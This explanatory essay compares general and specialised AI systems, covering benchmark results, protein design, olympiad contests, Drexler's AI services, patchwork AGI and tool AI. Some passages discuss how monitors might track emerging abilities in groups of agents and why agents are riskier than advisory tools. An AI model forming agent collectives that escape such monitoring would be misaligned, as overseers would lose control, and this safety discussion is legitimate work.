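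Hanson's blog post *Irreducible Detail* compares intelligence to code-breaking. There seems to be no general method for breaking every code, so a code-breaker has to know many particular things about codes and their weaknesses. Similarly, Hanson thinks brains are clever because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task. In his view, having more and better modules matters much more than how they fit together.

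In the interview, Hanson compared the brain to a program of 100,000 lines that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. Because a brain does its work in parallel, those 100 lines would take up 90% of its volume. A scientist could understand nine-tenths of the brain and still know almost nothing about the other 99,900 lines, which handle all the rare situations. When his interviewers suggested testing AI on a few things that bees can do, Hanson said he would be more satisfied by an artificial bee that could live in a hive.

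The computer scientist Rich Sutton agrees with him about the detail but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and therefore thinks researchers should stop trying to put them into machines by hand and build only the methods that can discover them.

A mind might have 100,000 parts and still come from a simple learning method. If engineers have to write every part, progress will be slow and spread across many firms. If one method can find most of the parts in data, a single laboratory with enough computing power might produce them all. Hanson saw that the crucial question was whether such a method could be found. He doubted that any easy learning algorithm would find what evolution had taken so long to find, and thought the methods of 2019 were very far from doing so.

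Language models are evidence against him here, since nobody wrote their grammar or their knowledge of tax law one rule at a time. Their mistakes fit his view better, because a model that solves research problems in mathematics but misreads a simple picture may well lack some of the small parts that evolution gave people.

The evidence from human evolution is similarly ambiguous. Hanson says that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that modest improvements in watching, copying and talking to one another were enough for people to accumulate culture. He takes this as a sign that there is no grand design for intelligence to discover. But it also means that a few modest changes produced an animal that could learn to use almost any tool its neighbours had invented, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a general learner.

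### Built-in knowledge and narrow focus

In his essay, Sutton's main lesson from the history of AI research is that methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake those built on researchers' knowledge of the subject. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power will stay the same, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what they know, and this does help for a while. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and the methods that can use the extra power move ahead in slightly more time than a typical project takes.

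His examples include chess, where many researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mostly by searching very deeply. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, though there the programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, systems with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Vision researchers once had programs look for edges and simple solid shapes, but later switched to neural networks with far fewer assumptions.

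Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but deny that it means general systems will beat specialised ones. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a program that predicts protein structures, but the program will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Sutton's own examples support them. Deep Blue, for instance, used a general method, search, but could only play chess.

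The paper's model case for specialisation is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the accuracy of protein structure prediction. But its designers used both an architecture made for the task and training aimed at it, so its success doesn't show how much was due to focus and how much to the kind of built-in knowledge that the paper expects to matter less over time. Researchers could find out by training one architecture twice with the same amount of computing, once on proteins alone and once on proteins along with everything else.

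### When one task gets in the way of another

The case for specialisation also has a biological version. In an essay for the website Edge, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby proposed an "iron law of intelligence": a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others. He concluded that no master algorithm could exist, and that intelligence grows by adding different programs together. Goldfeder and colleagues cite ecologists who found that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one.

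The blog post *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies that the trade-offs that limit evolved minds need not limit artificial ones. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on what its owner can eat, whereas a company can build another data centre if it needs a bigger model.

Still, machines can have a similar problem, which researchers call negative transfer. In training, each example pushes the model's parameters in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that example. If examples from one task push a parameter up and examples from another push it down, it may end up at a compromise value that suits neither task.

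A delivery company that wants to predict how long its deliveries take in two cities faces the same problem on a small scale. The true averages are 30 minutes in one city and 34 in the other, but individual deliveries vary around them with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. The company can estimate each average separately from n deliveries, or pool all the deliveries and use one estimate for both cities. The expected squared errors are

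$$\text{separate} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2n} + \left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation and d is the difference between the true averages. Pooling halves the error due to chance, because there is twice as much data, but adds an error because the cities really are different.

| Deliveries recorded in each city | Error of separate estimates | Error of one pooled estimate |
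|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 |

The company does better to pool deliveries across cities when it has five from each, and to keep them separate when it has fifty from each. In the same way, a general model should have the advantage on tasks that resemble others and have little data of their own, such as reading letters about an unusual insurance claim. A specialist should do better where the task is unlike others and data is plentiful, as in chess, where a program can generate as much data as its developers want by playing itself.

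The company's third option is to store what the cities have in common and a small correction for each. That takes more memory but gets much of the benefit of the other two options. Larger models have more room for such corrections, so negative transfer should become less of a problem as models grow, unless developers add conflicting tasks just as quickly. Goldfeder and colleagues note that some models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

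### The price of many separate tools

Sharing also saves money. A program that answers legal questions and one that answers medical questions both need to understand English, dates and what people usually mean. Building one general model for both means paying to develop this shared understanding once instead of twice. But a general model is usually larger, so it costs more each time someone uses it.

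Suppose the grounding costs S, and each use of the general model costs d more than a use of a specialised tool. If both do the job equally well and their other costs are the same, then building a separate tool saves money only if the number of uses, u, is large enough that

$$u \times d > S$$

If the grounding costs $10 million and the specialised tool saves one cent per use, it has to replace a billion uses of the general model to pay for itself. A specialised tool could easily make sense for filtering spam, but not for translating the minutes of a parish council. Fine-tuning lowers the number of uses needed, because a developer who starts with an existing model doesn't have to pay for the grounding again. Specialised products then become worthwhile for much smaller markets, but someone has to build the general model first.

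Businesses now make a similar case for small tools. *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026) reports the views of Shane Eleniak, chief product officer of the broadband company Calix, which has an interest in the matter. Engineers can often diagnose a fault in a home's internet connection with data from one piece of equipment, and Eleniak thinks companies shouldn't always use the largest model they can get for such problems. He compares the choice to hiring either a capable generalist with access to the manuals or a mechanic trained for that particular repair. Most car owners would choose the mechanic. But the mechanic could also have trained for something else, so the comparison supports fine-tuning a general model better than it supports building a narrow one from scratch.

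Gary Marcus's case is more about reliability. In *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential* (2025), he complained that the biggest companies were racing to build systems that could answer nearly any question. He wanted them to concentrate on narrow tools for particular problems in science, medicine, technology and education, and gave Google DeepMind and the self-driving car company Waymo as good examples. *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* quotes the core of his argument, that language models had always made things up and that 95% of companies that tried out AI in an MIT study found little or no return. He also cited the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's safety point that making general systems more autonomous isn't necessarily in people's interests.

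Marcus was arguing about what companies should build. He believes AGI is possible and could change the world, and on the same day he published the definition of AGI he had written with Hendrycks and others. The MIT figure is weak support for his advice, because disappointing results from AI trials don't show that narrow tools would have done better in the same companies. Waymo is a better example, though it also shows how much work a narrow tool can take, because a self-driving car has to cope with almost anything that can happen in a street.

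### What each side should expect to see

Szabo's prediction implies that specialised programs should have taken every job except those in which customers want a person by the time an AGI arrives, whereas Dai's view allows an AGI to arrive while people still do a great deal of other work. In late 2026, people still do most paid work of every kind, so anyone who accepts OpenAI's suggestion that the AGI era has begun should conclude that Szabo was wrong about the order. Others can withhold judgment, but his prediction becomes less plausible each time a general-purpose model takes over a job that had no good specialised tool.

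He also predicted that specialised programs would beat a general system at any particular task. A fair test would need a list of tasks that both sides agreed on in advance, with the same time and cost limits for every system. Even a few clear wins for a general system on commercially important tasks would refute his claim as stated, but not the more moderate claim that specialised programs usually win.

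Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to typically gain more than generalists as AI improves. Researchers could test this by training pairs of models of increasing size, with one model in each pair trained on a single field and the other on many. If the expectation is right, the specialist's lead in its own field should hold or widen as the models grow. If the lead shrank towards zero, that would suggest that the smaller general models had trailed only because they lacked capacity.

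Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if better architectures turned out to improve performance enormously. When he was an AI researcher, he noticed that papers emphasised a system's architecture, although good performance seemed to come mostly from work on the rest of the system. He suggested that teams build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, and measure how much each contributes. A 10% improvement from a better architecture would leave his view intact, but an improvement by a factor of 10 or 100 would mean that one discovery could put its owner far ahead.

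He also proposed watching a survey that rates how automated about 800 kinds of American job are, from one to five. Over two decades, the same roughly 25 mundane job features had predicted about half of the variation in these ratings, and changes in automation had almost no effect on wages or the number of workers. If AI consists of many small tools, those patterns should change slowly. A sudden change across many unrelated jobs at once would be hard to explain unless a more general kind of machine had arrived.

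Sales figures would be the most direct test of Szabo's claim about the market, once both sides agree on how to count fine-tuned models. One reasonable rule is to count a product as general if its developer could not have made it without a general model. By that rule, AlphaFold counts as specialised, while a legal assistant built on a language model counts as general, even if it only answers questions about law.

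## What happens when general and specialised systems are compared

Most specialised models that researchers have tested against general ones are fine-tuned language models, like that legal assistant. Engineers built others, such as AlphaFold, for a single task from the start. These two kinds have performed very differently.

The most useful comparison also depends on who is asking. A hospital choosing a model wants to know whether a medical one beats the best general one available to buy. A company that already has a general model and a large store of medical records wants to know whether training on the records would improve it. Whoever is paying wants to know how each model's quality compares with its cost. The same medical model can be the wrong choice for the hospital and still be good evidence that the company should train its model on the records.

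### Specialised models against the best general ones

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about chemistry, biology and materials science. Each question included laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements, and the answer had to follow from it. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, and the four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, nearly twice the 29.0% of the best specialised one, Intern-S2 Preview-397B.

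All four specialised models belong to the same Intern series, because few science models can handle images. The test therefore compares one family of models with models from most of the rest of the industry. The most common mistake was failing to read something precisely from a figure, not getting the science wrong. It made up about a third of a typical model's errors, and more training on chemistry papers may do little to reduce it.

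For *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 2,756 real medical cases from online communities where verified doctors answer questions. They turned the doctors' answers into checklists, with points off for harmful advice, and used these to mark 38 models. GPT-5.2, a general model, came first with 39.2%, and the best medical model, Baichuan M3, got 25.6%. But Baichuan M3 beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which got 18.3%, so Yan and colleagues go too far in concluding that general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-4.1 did the marking, which might have helped OpenAI's models.

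The gap was smaller in psychiatry. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) drew 5,188 questions from textbooks and casebooks. GPT-5 averaged 84.5% and MedGemma, Google's medical model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 78.5%. MedGemma was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and ahead of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss (72.3%), which has more than four times as many parameters. MedGemma also did best at naming the specific disorders a patient had, scoring 0.69 out of 1 against GPT-5's 0.52 on a measure that gives partial credit. When only a complete and correct list counted, the two models tied at 45%.

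### Smaller and older

A common weakness of these comparisons is that the specialised models are usually smaller and older than the general ones. The medical models that Fouda and colleagues considered had 8 to 70 billion parameters, where the size was known, and some dated from 2023 or 2024. The general models included DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-5, which was new. If a medical model does worse than GPT-5, the reason might be its specialisation, its size or its age.

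The pattern arises because a small company that wants to make a medical model can't download GPT-5, so it starts from an open-weight model, which is usually weaker. It then spends months collecting data and training, while the leading laboratories release something better. This lag matters to a hospital, which has to choose among the models that exist, but it isn't evidence that concentrating on medicine makes a model worse at medicine.

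Yan and colleagues try to account for model size. MedGemma scored 5.9% on their test and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 6.4%, so they infer that medical training is an efficient way to improve a small model. This inference is weak because Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash and both scores are very low. Qwen3-14B, a general model about half the size of MedGemma, scored 15.4% on the same test.

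A small general-purpose model can also outperform specialised ones overall. *The limits of bio-molecular modeling with large language models* (2026) tested thirteen language models on 26 tasks, many involving molecules and proteins. General-purpose models took the top two places, and the winner, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, has only 9 billion parameters. No model was best at everything, and some specialised models did well in their own areas.

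A laboratory with its own leading general model can avoid the problem. OpenAI announced a life-science model called GPT-Rosalind in April 2026. According to the site prg-sh.pages.dev, it scored 0.751 on BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, while the general GPT-5.4 scored 0.732. OpenAI's next general model could easily close that gap of 0.019.

### Specialised models against their own bases

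Comparing a specialised model with the general model it was built from is the cleanest way to find out what specialisation does. The two are the same size and share much of their training, so most of the difference between them should come from the extra training material.

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, compared general and specialised models as part of a study of 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. Their main measure is a win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others on the same test. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a small Llama model with UltraMedical, a version of it fine-tuned on medical text. The models had to pick the right definition of a medical term from five options and, in a second task, decide whether a word in a patient's notes was jargon. The word "tears", for example, is jargon in notes about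 a muscle but otherwise an everyday word.

| Fine-tuned model | Base | Test | Fine-tuned | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Questions with checkable answers | 0.378 | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Questions with checkable answers | 0.502 | 0.461 |
| Baichuan M3 | Qwen3 235B | Questions with checkable answers | 0.598 | 0.603 |
| Baichuan M3 | Qwen3 235B | Open-ended questions | 0.568 | 0.516 |
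| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Choosing definitions | 74.1% | 76.1% |
| UltraMedical 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Recognising jargon | 53.1% | 58.8% |

Medical training usually improved models' scores in Medmarks, but not by much. Some of the gain may come from preparing for the tests, because eight of the 30 benchmarks come with practice questions that any developer can train on.

Keng and Sun's result shows that the same kind of training can also harm performance. The difference on definitions is small enough to be chance, but the difference on jargon is not. UltraMedical tended to label almost any term in a patient's notes as jargon. In 367 of the 368 cases that it got wrong and the original model got right, it had labelled an ordinary term as jargon. It was also more often confident when it was wrong. Keng and Sun could close the gap by adjusting the weight of certain components inside the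 model, which suggests that fine-tuning had not destroyed the model's information about medical words. The result shows a possible risk of fine-tuning, but it can't be generalised because it comes from one small model whose base version did little better than chance at recognising jargon.

In LiveMedBench, Yan and colleagues report that general models beat medical ones, while in Medmarks, Warner and colleagues report that medical models beat their general counterparts. Both can be right, because Yan and colleagues were referring to the best general models, and Warner and colleagues to the base models from which the medical ones were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's win rate by 0.041, but Gemini 3 Pro, the leader on the same tests, was 0.202 above that base, so the medical training closed about a fifth of the gap. A company with medical records should probably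 use them for training, and a hospital should probably still buy the general model, unless it can't send patients' data to an outside firm.

### What each answer costs

The previous section's formula for when a separate tool pays for itself assumed that a general model costs more per use than a specialised one. Warner and colleagues' cost estimates show that this isn't always true. GPT-5.1 was the cheapest per question of the five leading commercial models they tested, and it had the second-highest win rate on questions with checkable answers. GLM-4.7, the best open-weight model on those questions, cost more per question to run on rented chips than the cheapest commercial models.

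The cost of running a model depends on how much text it produces as well as on its size. GLM-4.7 produced more than five times as much text as GPT-5.2 and had a slightly lower win rate. If a hospital's own medical model produces similarly long output, each use may cost more than a query to a commercial general model, in which case no amount of use would recover the cost of building it.

Specialisation can also cut costs. Baichuan M3, a medical model, was noticeably cheaper to run than Qwen3 235B, because Qwen3 generates very long reasoning before it answers. The two models performed almost equally well on questions with checkable answers.

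The savings are far larger with programs that don't use language at all. A phone can run a chess engine that would beat the world champion. A company that wants to sort parcels by size needs a camera and a few rules, and paying to run a language model on each parcel would be a waste.

### Where purpose-built systems still lead

The medical and scientific models described above all began as general models, so they count as general products too under the rule suggested in the previous section. Testing them against GPT-5 is closer to a comparison between specialised and all-round versions of a general system than between a general system and a single-purpose tool. Systems built for one task from the start are a harder test of generality, and several still outperform general models at their tasks.

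The clearest example is chess, where Stockfish, a free specialised engine, plays far better than any unaided language model. Stockfish can examine millions of positions a second, while a language model has to work through a position in words or rely on a learned sense of which moves are good. General methods have also helped in chess. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it beat the Stockfish of the day. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the method produced three specialised systems.

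The evidence from driving is more mixed. Waymo builds its driverless cars around software made for driving, which has to react in a fraction of a second using a computer in the car. But in 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose Gemini. They trained it to plan a path, spot other road users and map the road, and found that learning all three together made it better at each. This is evidence that tasks don't always interfere with each other, though these three are closely related. EMMA was too slow and needed too much computing power to put straight into a car.

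The most detailed evidence comes from proteins, which are chains of amino acids. In one test described in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), Tu and Chen asked general models to predict the next amino acid in proteins from little-studied families. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as models trained only on proteins. Models from other companies showed little or no sign of this ability, so general models don't seem to have it automatically.

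In the other test, PG-LLM, thirteen general models had to rank the altered proteins in each of 276 sets by how well they would work. The models had no tools and no information about the proteins' shapes. The best model beat most of the specialised programs that also work from the sequence alone, but not the leading specialised program.

Specialised systems are still improving too, and harnesses can help them as well as general ones. *A General Harness for Protein Foundation Model Fitness Prediction* (2026) presents software that goes around an existing protein model and adjusts its predictions. It improved the rankings of all 71 model set-ups tested. The best system, VenusREM2, reached an average correlation of 0.556 with laboratory measurements on ProteinGym, the collection that supplied most of PG-LLM's tasks. That was 0.038 above the previous best.

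### A general model designs proteins

Ranking existing proteins is easier than inventing new ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Given the shape of a target protein, such as one involved in inflammation, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shape of a small protein that might attach to it. A specialised model then supplied amino-acid sequences to produce that shape, and specialised software chose which candidates to make.

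OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached to their targets, while the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%. The two figures come from different experiments whose targets only partly overlapped, so the comparison is rough. At least one design attached to each of the five targets, but 18 of the 35 successes were for a single target and another target had just one.

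The models did better in a second experiment, which was easier because they started from small antibodies that already worked. They rewrote the parts that bind to a target, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

OpenAI also compared its models with specialised programs on computer tests. The table shows the laboratory result alongside some of the scores from these tests, as listed in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) on the Japanese site oaoage.

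| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised program |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that attached to a target in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2, with specialised help) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

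The last three rows are impressive for models not built for biology, but they need careful interpretation. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion at designing a protein around a fixed part, and only OpenAI's unreleased model scored above RFdiffusion. Some of the test answers may have been in the models' training data. The models were also weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold was built for.

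A cautious reading is that general models have caught up with specialised programs on some parts of protein design and still need them for others. The 10.9% came from GPT-6.2 combined with specialised software, and no one has reported what the model would have achieved alone in the laboratory. Still, OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes an earlier model, GPT-4b micro, that the company trained specifically for protein work, whereas GPT-6 covers the field as one subject among many.

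### Which kind arrived first

In competitive programming, contestants have a few hours to write programs that solve difficult puzzles. DeepMind built AlphaCode for this in 2022, and it did about as well as the median entrant. OpenAI later trained its general reasoning model o1 further on programming to make o1-ioi, named after the International Olympiad in Informatics. Its engineers also wrote a procedure for the contest, in which the model produced thousands of candidate programs and software grouped those that behaved alike and chose which to submit.

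OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the field, under the ordinary rules of the 2024 olympiad, which allow 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. Later the general model o3 scored 396 on the same problems with the ordinary 50 submissions and without the engineers' procedure. It had learned to write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a few months after the olympiad.

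In Olympiad mathematics, general systems caught up with specialised ones in about a year. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a separate geometry program, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of that year's six problems, enough for a gold medal score. Both worked from the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit.

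DeepMind gave the Gemini model that won gold extra training in mathematical reasoning and some tips on olympiad problems, so it was not quite an off-the-shelf model. But DeepMind did not have to build it around a formal language, and ordinary versions of Gemini could already write letters and plan holidays.

In both histories, a system aimed at the contest reached a high standard before a general one did, which supports the claim that tools come first, at least as to order. But the lead was short, and in programming the later specialised system was an adapted general model. In both fields, a general model also overtook the earlier specialised systems, contrary to Szabo's prediction about particular tasks.

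Looking only at fields where people built both kinds of system also makes specialised tools seem to come first more often than they do. It leaves out the jobs for which, as Dai pointed out, nobody has invented a specialised program. For example, general models were the first software that could explain a tax letter to a worried pensioner tolerably well, so there is no earlier tool to compare them with. The record is therefore weak evidence that specialised tools will cover most work before any general system can.

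There is better support for the more moderate claim that a specialised system often wins where someone can build a good one. Chess engines have always been stronger than general models, and AlphaFold has kept its lead in predicting protein structures. Both tasks are unusual and have plenty of their own data, and the delivery-company calculation favoured specialists for tasks like these. The result on fitting small molecules into proteins is harder to reconcile with that calculation, because a general model won on a highly technical task.

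A hospital deciding whether to train its own model therefore has to consider how long any advantage would last. If the work takes two years and the model is only slightly better than general models at reading doctors' letters, a general model may well overtake it before staff have learned to use it. A program that controls a radiotherapy machine is a safer investment, because it has to be fast and predictable, and knowledge of other subjects would not make it better at the job.

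## How separate tools combine into a general system, and when people drop out of the loop

A hospital with separate programs for scans, dictation and the rota still needs people to choose between them, carry results from one to the next and notice problems that none of them covers. If software did those jobs too, the hospital might have something close to a general system, even though no program in it was general. Several researchers think AGI could arise this way. How much this would differ from building a single general system depends mostly on what replaces those people.

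### Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler worked out the idea in most detail in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and he wanted people to think of AI as a range of products rather than a mind. He described AI systems as providing services, meaning that they perform the tasks developers build them for. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, returns it in another language and is then finished. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* imagines one that can handle complicated puns in hundreds of languages, and points out that it would still be only a translation app. The review also compares services to physical machines, noting that evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately.

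Such a collection has the gap that Wei Dai pointed out to Szabo, which is that many problems have no tool. Drexler answers that making AI systems is itself a series of tasks. Developers can automate each one, from gathering data and proposing designs to training and testing systems. Together, the automated steps form a service that develops new services. For example, a museum might want software to read faded labels in one eighteenth-century curator's handwriting. One program could collect examples, another could train a model on them, and a third could test it on labels the staff have already deciphered, giving the museum a new tool.

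Progress could then speed up, because better services would help make still better ones. No program would have to rewrite itself in the way many earlier writers had imagined. People would set the goals, with help from models trained to predict what people approve of.

Drexler equated general intelligence with the ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, the whole arrangement is general, although no single part has to be. This sounds odd partly because people learn their jobs by doing them, so we are used to finding learning and skill in the same person. But a company can train a system in one place and run fixed copies of it elsewhere. Agents can be one kind of product of this arrangement, but Drexler thought that general agents offered "no compelling value" beyond what services could provide.

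The service that makes the others may itself be a general system, since it has to understand what each customer wants, whether that is the museum or someone who needs help with tides or a divorce. According to Slate Star Codex, Drexler accepted that some services would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to learn as they went, but denied that they had to be agents. So he disagreed with people who expect AGI less about breadth than about whether a broad system must also pursue goals in the world. The reviewer was unsure Drexler was right, suggesting that agents might be easier to train than equally capable services, and that people would want to build agents if they were more effective.

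### After large language models

OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper a month after Drexler's report came out. When Drexler reassessed the report in 2023, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one kind of model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his framework fitted, because companies were using fine-tuning and prompts to give these general models limited roles.

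He conceded more about agents. He had argued that a single general agent would be more complicated than a system of services, but he now thought language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument by putting so many abilities into one network. General agents looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them, though he still saw no good reason to.

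Drexler was right that people would mostly use general models for limited jobs. But his theory is hard to disprove if a thousand separate programs and one model with a thousand uses both count as AI services. The difference matters to forecasters because a laboratory can release one model, with all its uses, on a single day. Drexler's low opinion of agents has held up less well, since programmers now give whole tasks to agents and come back later for the finished work.

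### Patchwork AGI

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a version in which the parts are agents and nobody has to plan the whole. They call it patchwork AGI. The agents have complementary skills and tools, and although none is general alone, together they can do what a general system could. The agents might cooperate like the staff of a firm or buy one another's help in a market.

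Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for news and company filings. A third pulls the revenue and income figures out of the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends in them. The coordinator then turns the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to form largely because of cost. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became cheap, a specialist might be slightly cheaper. These groups also depend heavily on how easily agents can find and use one another. Shared technical standards for connecting agents and tools may therefore matter as much as better agents, because a company won't assemble a team of twelve agents if connecting each one takes a month.

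Tests of individual agents could entirely miss what the agents can do together. Suppose a job needs three skills and each of three agents has one of them. Each agent alone scores zero on the whole job, but if each does its own part correctly nine times out of ten, together they complete it 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of the time. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores are a milder case, since the same model did far better once its harness let it keep its reasoning.

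Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose watching groups of agents as well. Monitors could track the hardest tasks that any group routinely completes, how quickly new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether some agents form a stable core and exchange a lot of information. There might be no clear moment when general intelligence arrives. Ability could build up slowly, or jump when someone introduces a better coordinator.

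*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how a division of labour could start by itself. Agents meet in pairs, and each either goes or defers, like drivers at a narrow bridge. If both go, each loses a point, and if both defer, each gets three. If one goes and the other defers, they get six and two, an average of four. Agents who can't tell whose turn it is choose at random and average 2.5. But each agent carries a visible record of its past behaviour, which helps the others guess its role, and playing that role reinforces the record.

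In this model, roles take hold when the product of four quantities is greater than one: how long the records last, how well agents interpret them, how clearly the records come through, and how strong the shared conventions are. Because the four multiply, a modest improvement in any of them can push the group over the threshold. Depending on the mix of conventions, roles then appear one at a time or many at once. Puelma Touzel argues that a platform's operator could predict which will happen by looking at correlations among the agents' records. The agents here are simple equations, not language models, and having roles is far from being able to do most cognitive tasks. The result makes a sudden patchwork AGI easier to imagine, but it is little evidence that one is likely.

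The weakness of the financial report example is the coordinator, which has to know what the report is for, decide what to ask the other agents and notice when the figures don't fit the news. This is a large part of a human analyst's job. An agent that could coordinate equally well on any subject would already be close to general. Tomašev and colleagues reply that a patchwork might not need a central coordinator, because agents could borrow skills from one another directly. But each agent would then have to recognise what it couldn't do and which other agent could do it, so the system would still need the general skill, spread across its agents.

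The four agents could also be four copies of one model with different instructions and tools. Tomašev and colleagues mention this as an advantage, since copies may be easier to keep working towards the same goal. But a patchwork of copies would be hard to distinguish from a general-purpose model in an elaborate harness.

### Societies of small models

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose that engineers build such a collection on purpose. They object to the electricity and water that ever-larger models consume, and they think these models reason well only in fields such as mathematics and coding, which already have precise rules. They would give other fields a similar structure, such as a map of how diseases, symptoms and drugs are related, and use it to generate exercises for a small model. The result would be a "domain-specific superintelligence",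 better than people in one field and perhaps small enough to run on a phone.

A small general-purpose model would receive each request and pass questions to these specialists. If asked to evaluate a new drug, it would send some questions to a legal model and others to a biochemistry model, and the two would then reconcile their findings. If the law changed, the owner could replace the legal model without retraining the rest. Belova and colleagues argue that if such a society of models could outperform large general models in every field, AI research would no longer need to aim for a single giant model.

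That condition may well not hold. The medical models in the previous section did better than the general models they came from, but mostly did worse than the best general models available. Questions that cross fields are also a problem. A rare side effect might change which rules apply to a drug, but the legal model won't have information about the side effect, and the biochemistry model won't have information about its legal significance. The small model in front has to make the connection, a job that needs broad knowledge more than any other in the society, even though this model is meant to be the least expert member.

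### One network with specialised parts

Some large language models already have a division of labour inside them. A language model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them will process each token. The output of such a layer is

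$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, T(x) is the set of experts the router has chosen, E is an expert's output and g is the weight the router gives it. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them per token. It has about 47 billion parameters in total, but only about 13 billion of them work on any one token. This gives it much of the capacity of a large model with less computation.

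Despite their name, the experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't usually specialise in subjects as a doctor, a lawyer or a chemist does. Mistral's researchers checked which experts handled texts on subjects such as biology and philosophy, and found no obvious pattern. The router's choices seemed to depend more on the form of the text, such as the indentation in computer code. Engineers also train the experts and the router together, so an expert taken out of the network would be useless. Belova and colleagues' legal model, by contrast, would still work on its own, and another company could sell a replacement.

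Whether a mixture-of-experts model is one system or many therefore depends on why someone is asking. An engineer who worries that training on one task will worsen performance on another has reason to treat the experts as separate. For someone forecasting when AGI will arrive, the model is one system, because one company trains it and releases it all at once. It is more useful to ask whether different firms can make and sell the parts separately, and who or what decides which part does the work, than to count the parts.

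### Tools that only advise

For most collections of tools, the answer to that last question is still a person, and some people have wanted to keep it that way for safety. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed what he called tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a review of the organisation that later became MIRI. He thought the organisation had neglected this alternative to machines that act on their own.

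Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and lets the driver decide whether to follow it. He pictured such software as first calculating which action would do best by some measure, then presenting the answer. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can build the first without giving the software the power to act. Karnofsky thought a tool could be an AGI, able to advise on anything, and be "extraordinarily useful" while being far safer than an agent.

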